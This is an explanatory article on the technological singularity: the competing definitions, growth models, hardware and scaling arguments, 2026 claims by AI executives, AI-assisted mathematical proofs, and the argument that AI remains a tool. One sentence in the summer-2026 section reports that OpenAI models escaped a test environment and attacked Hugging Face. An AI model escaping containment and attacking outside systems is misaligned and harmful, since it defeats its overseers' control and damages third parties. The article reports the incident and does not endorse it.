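# Claims that new computing tools will not bring a technological singularity, and the record of overstated AI promises

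## What a technological singularity is and what its deniers deny

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological growth, usually driven by machine intelligence, speeds up beyond human prediction or control. Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point at which a function has no finite value, and writers on technology borrowed it in the 1950s. Some of them expect such a point within decades, or think it has already come. Others reply that larger memories, faster chips and better AI software only give people more useful tools, and they cite seventy years of broken promises about AI as a reason for doubt. The two sides often argue about different claims, because people on each side use the term in several senses.

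### Three meanings of the word

The best-known version comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so once people built the first ultraintelligent machine, it could design a better machine than they could. Each new machine could then design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

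Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that beats people at everything, but his argument uses only its ability to design machines. A system that was superb at AI research and poor at most other things could start the loop without being ultraintelligent in Good's sense. The argument also has a gap, because "better" can mean only slightly better. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and its successor scores 150, but each later gain is half the size of the one before, giving scores of 175, 187.5, and so on. Every machine in that line is better than its maker, as Good required, but none ever reaches 200. An explosion therefore requires a further premise about how large the improvements are.

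Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, defined the singularity as the point at which human forecasts stop working. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought Good had caught the essence of the runaway, but he called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought it could also come about without AI alone. Computer networks and their users might "wake up" together, interfaces might make their users superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He quoted Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century but set his own dates later, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

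In the essay that made the word "singularity" popular, Vinge also described how one might never happen. Engineers would fail to automate the design work that better hardware requires, performance would level off, and people would have some very powerful machines but no runaway progress. Many deniers today believe something close to this.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the term and gave it a third meaning. In *The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a period, rather than a single point, in which technological change is so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. The central change is a merger of biological and machine intelligence, after which most "human" intelligence is no longer biological. Kurzweil based this prediction on an exponential trend in information technology, especially hardware. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the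 singularity is already here*, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merger around 2045.

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil describe different things. Good's loop of machines designing their successors could run inside a few laboratories while nobody merges with a machine, and brain implants could transform human life without that loop. Vinge's version is also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's. Vinge holds that no model works for the period after the singularity, but Kurzweil dates the merger to 2045 and describes life after it, which requires such a model.

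### What has to grow, and how fast

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, makes it easier to test in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He follows earlier scholars in splitting the claim into three parts: a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a break in human history as the result. In the version he examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of AI systems that improve themselves, and the break comes when machines are so far ahead that they determine humanity's future. Advocates differ on how far ahead that is. One pair requires a hundred to a thousand times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad leaves aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he finds contentious but worth serious study.

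"Accelerating growth" needs some care. The table follows three quantities that all start at 10 and all stand at 12 a year later.

| Years elapsed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear: adds 2 a year | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Exponential: adds 20 percent a year | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 | 29.9 |
| Hyperbolic: 60 divided by the years left until year 6 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 | no value |

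Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays constant (here, a little under four years). Hyperbolic growth, the usual model of faster-than-exponential growth, adds a rising percentage, here from 20 percent in the first year to 100 percent in the fifth. Doubling from 10 to 20 takes three years, from 15 to 30 takes two, and from 30 to 60 takes one. In year 6 the formula divides by zero, which mathematicians call a singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic curve must stop being accurate at some point before the date of its singularity.

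Whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic depends on the strength of the feedback. Growth is exponential when the rate of gain is proportional to the level already reached (dx/dt = kx). It is hyperbolic when the rate of gain rises with, for instance, the square of that level (dx/dt = kx²). If ability feeds back into progress less than proportionally, growth is slower than exponential, so a feedback loop alone is not enough for runaway growth.

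People misunderstand each other most easily about exponential growth. A quantity that starts at 10 and grows 20 percent a year gains 2 in the first year, 2.4 in the second and about 2.9 in the third. This growth can correctly be called accelerating, because the yearly gains increase, or steady, because the rate stays the same. Kurzweil placed the present near the "knee" of an exponential curve, where it turns from nearly flat to nearly vertical, but an exponential curve has no such point. Where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis.

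Thorstad's figures show how much the choice of curve matters. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 percent a year, but 20 years if it doubled every two years. In a hyperbolic model he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Fast growth also has to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would grow hyperbolically to infinity by 2026. It is now 2026, population growth has slowed, and Thorstad cites a projection that the total will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The 1960 model fitted a real trend, and the mistake was to extend it. That mistake is hard to avoid with only early data. After two years, the three quantities in the table are 14, 14.4 and 15, and telling them apart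 would require very good measurements.

### Four denials

The strongest claim deniers make is that a singularity is impossible. Vinge named the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as respected opponents of machine minds, and accepted that if they were right, there might never be a singularity. But Good's loop needs only machines that do the design work, whether or not they really think. Physical limits on computing are a better reason to call a singularity impossible, though those limits might be far above human abilities. The argument that no amount of calculation adds up to intelligence comes closest to supporting the claim. Thorstad does not go so far, and says that his own reasons for doubt do not make the hypothesis physically impossible.

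A more cautious denier grants that machines may one day far surpass people and doubts only that present methods will get them there. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent example, accepts in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that superintelligence may come, though most likely not in this decade. The argument from hardware best supports this kind of denial, because if current systems lack some faculty, more memory and more chips may yield only a bigger system that lacks it. But methods change, so a denial that is right when made can be out of date a year later.

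Other deniers, such as Thorstad, accept fast progress but deny that it will run away. Thorstad concedes, for the sake of argument, that machines may come near human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. Diminishing returns support his view, since a loop in which each improvement is harder to find than the last may behave like the series that never reached 200. Bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power or of real-world testing, also limit growth. This denial can be tested by measurement, because in a runaway the doubling times of AI capability would keep getting shorter.

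A denier can also accept nearly every claim about the machines but reject the predicted consequences. Firms may take years to reorganise around very capable systems, and people may keep the important decisions for themselves. The argument that AI systems remain tools supports this view, as would economic statistics that kept changing at their old pace. Someone who holds this view rejects Kurzweil's singularity but does not have to reject Good's.

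The record of broken promises is evidence about forecasters, and people cite it to support whichever of the four denials they hold.

People often confuse these positions. Some argue, perhaps rightly, that AI progress will not run away because research gets harder as it goes on, and then conclude that AI will change little. That does not follow, because intelligence that doubled every two years, without any runaway, would still grow a thousandfold in two decades. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake just as often, treating AI's rapid improvement as proof of a singularity, even though people who deny only the runaway do not dispute that improvement.

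### The quarrel of summer 2026

"We're now, like, in the singularity," said Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in an interview released by the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July 2026. ABC News reported the remark in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about the attack and other recent advances, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had more cautiously placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

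Journalists had to define the singularity themselves, and their definitions differed. ABC News described it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself and sets off progress that may be hard to control. The Week defined it as the point at which people can no longer keep up with that self-improvement, and Quiroz-Gutierrez as AI that surpasses humans. Altman used the word more loosely than any of them. He described AI as moving along an exponential curve with no single tipping point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. Taken literally, that description matches the middle row of the table, where growth is fast and no singularity ever occurs. It is hard to see what would count against Altman's gradual version, since, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, each new capability could pass for another sign that the transformation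 has arrived.

Marcus fairly complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. He then tried several definitions (an age of abundance, loss of human control, a merger with machines, an inability to see into the future, and Good's ultraintelligent machine) and concluded that none had been met. To test Good's definition, he listed ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, current systems could do no more than two.

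Marcus is almost certainly right that no existing machine fits Good's definition, but a machine that fails most of the ten tasks could still start the loop if it is good enough at AI research. His other main evidence is that employers boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired people. This is evidence against the existence of AI that can do any job and against rapid social change, but it has little bearing on what happens inside an AI laboratory. Among other critics, Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, two professors at the University of Sydney, rejected the whole comparison of human and machine intelligence.

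Later claims had more content, though it again varied. The founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. They conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", as Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity*. Stripe's evidence was a surge in new companies and in how fast they grew, which does not show whether machines are designing better machines.

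Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, declared in a lecture in October that the singularity had begun this year. His idea of it was closer to Good's, a loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries that make better AI possible. Yet in the same lecture, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), he presented an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which American national output rises from about $31 trillion to roughly $44 trillion by 2030. If Vinge's singularity had begun, a model of national output four years ahead would not deserve much trust.

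### How companies train and run a current model

The Week quotes Bostrom as seeing the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, generation after generation. He also said that current AI cannot learn continually, and compared using it to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This limitation comes from how companies make these systems.

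A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a neural network, which uses a fixed procedure and a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random. The company runs text through the network in short pieces called tokens, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program compares these probabilities with the token that follows, calculates how to change each weight to improve the prediction, and adjusts it slightly. After trillions of tokens the network predicts text well, which it could hardly do without having learned a good deal of grammar, fact and method. In a second stage, engineers train the model on examples of good answers, on ratings of its replies, and on tasks with a checkable result, such as writing a program that has to pass tests. This stage adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers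 that scored well more likely.

After training, the weights stay fixed until the company trains the model again. When someone uses the model, software passes the user's text through the network, picks the next token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The model may produce thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning along the way. If the software also lets the model run programs, search the web or edit files over many steps, engineers call it an agent. Notes in a file can carry over from one task to the next, but the work doesn't change the weights.

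If Good's loop runs today, it runs through a laboratory rather than inside a single machine that rewrites itself while it works. Models write code, propose changes to the training method and carry out experiments. People or other models choose among the results, and a new training run produces the successor. One full turn usually takes months and a great deal of compute (the amount of calculation a job uses). The laboratory uses compute to train the new model, run finished models and test research ideas. More compute can therefore mean a larger model, more copies of an existing one (or longer reasoning by each copy), or more experiments, and these need not have the same effect on intelligence.

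## Whether more memory and computing power amount to more intelligence

Kurzweil popularized the case for a singularity as an argument about hardware, first in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and then in a 2001 essay that set out his "law of accelerating returns". The law holds that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. When one technology nears its limits, engineers switch to another, as they did when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors. On this view, Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the latest part of a much longer trend.

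Kurzweil expresses the law in terms of V, the computing power that a dollar buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because faster computers speed up research. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which makes its growth exponential. Kurzweil also lets spending on computing grow exponentially, which makes the growth doubly exponential. The doubling time then keeps shrinking, but the curve has a finite value at every date, so his equations contain no singularity in the mathematical sense. They also assume that new knowledge never gets harder to find, which many critics dispute.

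From there the argument runs to machine intelligence in five steps.

1. The computing power that a given sum buys will go on growing exponentially for decades.
2. The human brain performs a finite number of operations per second, and scientists can estimate it.
3. Affordable computers will therefore match the brain's computing power and then pass it.
4. Programmers will have software that makes good use of this power at about the same time.
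5. A machine with the brain's computing power and suitable software will match the brain's intelligence, and a machine with more power will have more intelligence.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter cites Kurzweil's estimate that the brain can perform 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second. According to Hutter, three methods point to that range: counting neurons and synapses, scaling up simulations of small pieces of brain, and comparing speech-recognition programs with the part of the brain that handles hearing. Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), shows how rough the counting is. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second in all. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations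 to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Supercomputers passed 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008 and 10¹⁶ in 2011, close to the date in Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that a supercomputer would match the computing power of one brain in 2009. These machines did not produce human-level intelligence, because nobody knew what program to run. Kurzweil never claimed that hardware alone would be enough, but this outcome shows that predictions of human-level AI depend mostly on their assumptions about software.

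### The brain as a moving target

Gerald Loeb, a professor of biomedical engineering at the University of Southern California, rejects the estimate of the brain's capacity in *Why we needn’t fear the “singularity”* (2015). He accepts that engineers can soon put as many transistors on a chip as the brain has neurons. But a single neuron processes information in a vastly more complex way than a transistor, and neuroscientists keep finding more of that complexity. Loeb compares this with space travel. Rockets improved quickly, but astronomers meanwhile discovered that the universe was far larger than anyone had thought, so the goal of crossing it receded faster than the rockets advanced.

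The comparison is weaker than it looks, because neuroscientists' discoveries do not make the brain more complex, just as astronomers' discoveries did not move the Moon. If Kurzweil's figure were a thousand times too low, correcting it would add ten doublings, or fifteen years at Hutter's rate of one doubling every year and a half. Loeb's argument works only if the estimate keeps rising exponentially, and he does expect something like that. He also assumes that a machine has to copy the neuron's details to match what the neuron achieves. He did grant that dense networks of "1950s style neurons" would be hugely disruptive and would probably make whole professions obsolete. This concession has held up better than the rest of the essay, since today's language models consist of such simple units.

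In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that human-level software requires a scientific understanding of how people think, and that faster chips do not speed up that understanding. As scientists get further into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and their theories become more complicated, which slows progress. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They added that the law of accelerating returns describes past behaviour and, unlike a law of physics, could stop holding.

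Kurzweil replied within days, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. The brain's design has to fit into the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, and he attributed roughly half of that to the brain. Most of the brain's apparent complexity must then come from repeated patterns and from learning. He also denied that software lags behind hardware. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, which is about 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

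The planning example shows only that one well-defined kind of software improved, and programmers had known exactly what they wanted from it. The genome argument doesn't prove Kurzweil's point either, since a short recipe can produce a result that nobody understands. But it includes the idea, which later proved important, that a fairly short program can produce great complexity if it learns. Engineers later built language models this way, without any theory of human thought and without being able to explain in detail how the finished network works. Allen and Greaves may well have been right about the pace of brain science, but they were wrong to think that progress in AI depended on it.

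### Speed, memory and the meaning of intelligence

*AI and the doomsday scenario*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter HxSTEM, grants that computers have far better memory than people and calculate far faster, but denies that these abilities are all there is to intelligence. The chess program Stockfish beats every grandmaster, yet it isn't necessarily smarter than the people who designed it, some of whom may play badly.

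Storing more data does not by itself make a computer more intelligent. A disk can hold every recorded game of chess, but it cannot choose a move. More memory helps a language model indirectly. The model's weights have to fit into the chips' memory, so more memory allows a larger network, whose abilities then depend on training.

Much of the essay concerns what the word "intelligence" should cover, and the author includes taste, faith, empathy and moral sense. Good's loop does not depend on that definition. The author's more serious claim is that present systems get better at objectives people give them, while great scientific advances come from a change of concepts. Astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets by adding circles upon circles, called epicycles. With modern computers they could have added more and predicted eclipses superbly, but they would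 never have found Kepler's laws or Newton's gravity. The author asks what measure of error a machine could reduce to arrive at the theory of evolution, and says that enthusiasts can offer no credible example of an AI system that produced new mathematical concepts.

An objective that rewards simplicity as well as accuracy would partly answer the essay's challenge. An ellipse describes a planet's path with far fewer numbers than a stack of epicycles, so a program that looked for the shortest accurate description would select the ellipse. The program would still need a way to find the ellipse, which such an objective doesn't provide. However, the essay's description of language models as only predicting the next word is out of date, since companies now also train them on tasks with checkable results.

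Hutter argues that a rapid increase in computational resources, which he calls a "speed explosion", need not bring an intelligence explosion. He starts from an argument he credits to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. If computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves programs, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite.

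If engineers speed up an entire simulated world, including its intelligent inhabitants, nobody inside notices any change except that the world outside seems to slow down. If the engineers use the extra computing power to add inhabitants instead, each one stays as intelligent as before, although the larger society may invent things faster. An inhabitant gets more thought for each decision only if it is sped up relative to its surroundings, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can extract from limited information. Vinge made a similar point in 1993 when he asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

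Intelligence may also have an upper limit. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy, and a faster player can only find it sooner. Chess has one too, but no feasible computer could calculate it, so players can keep improving without reaching it. Hutter helped develop a measure of intelligence as average success across all the environments an agent might face, with more weight on simple ones. The measure runs from zero to one and has a theoretical maximum. He doubts that humans are close to that maximum but says he cannot rule it out.

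Speed still matters. Many AI algorithms give better answers the longer they run, and current language models often do when they write out more intermediate reasoning. Hutter himself concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. Speed alone could also change the world considerably. A thousand ordinary researchers who did a century's work in a year would get far more done than everyone else, even if none was cleverer than a human colleague.

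### If every improvement is harder than the last

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam accepted that machines might design better machines but argued that the difficulty would rise too steeply for runaway improvement. Gwern quotes and answers two of his early blog posts in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam pointed out that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size, and supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. If a human team of ability 1 can manage a design of difficulty 1, a mind of ability 2 can manage difficulty 2, and the best mind it can design has ability √2, or about 1.41. That mind is more capable than the team but only about 70 percent as capable as its designer.

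The example has a flaw. The team had supposedly just built a mind of ability 2, a task of difficulty 4 under the square law. If a team of ability 1 can manage difficulty 4, that mind should manage difficulty 8 and design a mind of ability 2.83. In his second post, Naam starts by assuming that a mind of ability 1 can create one of ability 2. Each new ability is then twice the square root of the one before, as the upper row of the table shows.

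| Generation | Human team | 1st AI | 2nd AI | 3rd AI | 4th AI | 5th AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same resources each time | 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Resources double each time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

With fixed resources, ability rises towards 4 but never reaches it. Naam's conclusion therefore still holds after the correction, although the machines' ability no longer declines.

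Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, first objects that a machine could always make a successor as intelligent as itself by copying itself. A ceiling on intelligence would also not make the event unimportant, since neither Good nor Vinge required intelligence to grow forever. Four times the ability of the whole team that started the process would already be a great deal. The more damaging objection is that Naam held resources constant. The lower row of the table applies the same square law but gives each generation twice the resources of the last, and ability then doubles every time. The square law alone therefore does not determine whether growth levels off, although twenty generations of doubling would need about a million times the original resources.

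Gwern also rejects the wider argument that many problems are provably too hard for any machine. Such proofs usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of a hopeless problem, yet by 2007 programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 places that was within 0.0474 percent of the optimum. Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern notes that a human brain has 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and that humans control the planet even though each extra neuron brings clearly diminishing returns.

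I think the main weakness of the complexity argument is that it describes how hard problems are, while people want to know how much one problem-solver can outdo another. But Gwern does not show that a runaway will happen, and says that establishing AI's limits would take a much more detailed analysis of algorithms and resources. Naam returned to the question in 2026 with newer data.

### What more compute has bought

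Since 2020 researchers have been able to measure part of what language models gain from more computing power. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and recorded how badly each predicted the next token of text. When they used compute efficiently, the error fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by about 11%. At that rate, halving the error takes about a million times as much compute.

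In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their model of 70 billion weights beat one of 280 billion that had used about the same amount of training compute. Their formula also includes a minimum error that no model can get below, because some of any text is unpredictable.

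These results support the critics. Exponential improvement in hardware yields only a steady percentage reduction in error, and each equal reduction requires ten times as much computing power as the one before. The measurements contradict the expectation that intelligence will rise in proportion to computing power, which a crude version of Kurzweil's argument implies.

A model's prediction error doesn't directly measure its ability, because a small improvement per step can turn an unreliable system into a useful one. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes about 37 percent of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time finishes about 90 percent. The scaling laws don't predict at what error a model will be able to prove a theorem.

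Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and error, drew a more favourable conclusion about compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Then, as computing got cheaper, simpler general methods that searched through possibilities or learned from data overtook those programs. Sutton thought the contents of minds were too complex to write in by hand, and concluded that researchers should build methods that can discover this complexity. Allen and Greaves had taken the same complexity as a reason to expect delay.

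The lesson concerns which methods win in the long run, not whether any particular method will keep improving. Sutton said in 2025 that language models depend heavily on human knowledge and may lose out to systems that learn from experience. Still, his lesson predicts that the same general method should work in many fields, which the older critics did not expect. Hutter's example of narrowness in 2012 was the computer Deep Blue, which could only play chess. In July 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. The companies had built them on the same kind of network that writes code and answers letters.

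### The mathematics results of 2026

Research mathematics is a harder test than a math contest because nobody knows the answer beforehand. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes six months of results. In May, an OpenAI language model settled a fairly well-known geometry problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 results at once.

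The most striking results concern the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. If true, it would tell mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread. In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but in the attempt had raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

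That judgement lasted about three months. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the volunteers who maintain Lean and its main library certified it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. An error now seems very unlikely. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution.

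The machine's share of the credit is harder to judge. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One technique in that proof fails for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and admitted that he had not yet mastered its part of the argument. The length of the code is a poor measure of its depth, since he told critics that it was "full of garbage" and that much of it might prove unnecessary, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

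The proof also provides little evidence about the effect of computing power alone. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that it was unclear how much computing power Alpöge and Claude had used. The amount used on the problem may have risen between August and November, but the model and the human guidance may also have improved, and nobody outside Anthropic can separate these causes.

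The evidence on the HxSTEM author's challenge about new concepts is strong but incomplete. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. A proof now exists, and if Tao was right it contains one or the other, but no human yet fully understands it and one of its main ideas came from Alpöge. An earlier result is a clearer test. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement on the way to the full one. Human experts have since worked through that proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). That proof is hard to describe as merely faster work on a routine task.

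The results do not show how far such ability extends beyond mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, including the improvement of AI. Understanding AI allows that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics suits present training methods unusually well because a computer can check a proof with little compute and near certainty. AI research is only partly checkable. A laboratory can score a new model on a test, but each experiment takes time and compute, and researchers have no checker for deciding in advance which questions justify an experiment.

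## The argument that AI systems remain tools

Levent Alpöge supplied the starting point for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude worked out much of what followed. Many people who reject the idea of a coming singularity would describe this as a mathematician using a powerful tool. A tool's user decides what it is for, and tools do not set out to make better tools. Someone who sees AI systems as tools may therefore conclude that people will always control the pace of progress.

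### Fixed weights and outside goals

When Altman and Musk announced the singularity in the summer of 2026, Riemer and Peter (2026) answered in *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* that AI systems do "exactly what we built them to do, extremely fast". Because the systems' output is partly random, they sometimes act in ways that nobody thought to block. Riemer and Peter see this as a reason for guardrails, governance and education, not as a sign that people are losing control of AI.

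The argument is strongest for a single finished model. Its weights stay fixed in use, so it does not improve itself, and its goals come from the developer who trained it and the user who gives it a task.

A laboratory can still improve the next model, even though each release is fixed. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that learning and performance go together in people but not in software. A surgeon learns while operating and can pass the skill on only by teaching. A developer, by contrast, can collect the experience of many running copies, train a new version on it, and install that version everywhere.

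Suppose a laboratory takes twelve months to build a model, and each model, with its weights fixed, lets the staff build its successor in two-thirds of the previous time. The next models then take 8 months, 5.3 months and 3.6 months. Progress speeds up even though no model learns anything after its training ends. Fixed weights still slow the process, because any new learning has to wait for the next training run. This delay is a good reason to doubt a takeoff within days, but a much weaker reason to doubt one over several years.

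Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. A single self is hard to identify in a laboratory, where staff, models and computers all contribute. The research organisation METR estimates that AI assistance explains most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic, and that estimate concerns all of these working together. The improvement loop also runs when the goal comes from outside, as when a company tells its models to help build a better model.

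Mohamed El Louadi, a management scholar in Tunis, writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that every major advance in model design between 2023 and 2025 began with human researchers. Even when programs search for improvements, people define what the programs may change and how to score the results. Drexler described the same division of labour in 2019, when programs had already found better training procedures and network designs, but within limits that people set. He expected fundamental ideas to depend on human insight for some time, but thought that automating the narrow searches could greatly speed up the testing of those ideas.

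El Louadi's facts are therefore consistent with a loop that speeds up while people remain part of it. They do suggest a limit, since a laboratory that gets all its new ideas from people can only progress as fast as people come up with them. Salvaggio cites Anthropic's claim in May that Claude had written 80 percent of the company's merged code, but this does not show that the limit has gone, because a model, like a programmer, can write code for someone else's idea.

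### No single ladder

Riemer and Peter also reject the idea that machines are catching up with people. The Week quotes them as saying there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Because the systems talk like people, users imagine a mind behind the words, which Riemer and Peter call "anthropomorphic seduction".

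In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used program for building neural networks, developed this idea into an argument against an intelligence explosion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superhuman AI, quoted and answered the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet held that intelligence is always specialised, as an octopus's is for being an octopus. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence. People with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world or solve problems everyone thought unsolvable. He concluded that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a surrounding world, all of which have to develop together. He compared improving only the brain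 to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when one averages over all possible problems. The theorem is true, but the average includes worlds with no regularities at all, where a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. MIRI's reply uses coin flips to show why this matters. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple method for learning from experience, estimates the chance of heads as

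(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2).

The table compares it with a method that always gives heads a 73 percent chance and with a person who looks for patterns. Each has seen 200 flips, in which heads came up exactly as often as expected.

| Behaviour of the coin | Fixed guess | Laplace's rule | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads 73% of the time | 73% | 72.8% | about 73% |
| Heads 7% of the time | 73% | 7.4% | about 7% |
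| Heads and tails strictly alternate | 73% | 50% | nearly certain of each flip |

The fixed guess does slightly better than Laplace's rule in the first row and is useless in the others. Laplace's rule works for any coin with a constant bias but misses the alternation, which a person spots at once. None of these methods is best in every conceivable world, but in a world with patterns some are clearly more general than others. Humans are more general than octopuses in this sense, which is why people have walked on the Moon, and a machine could be more general than humans.

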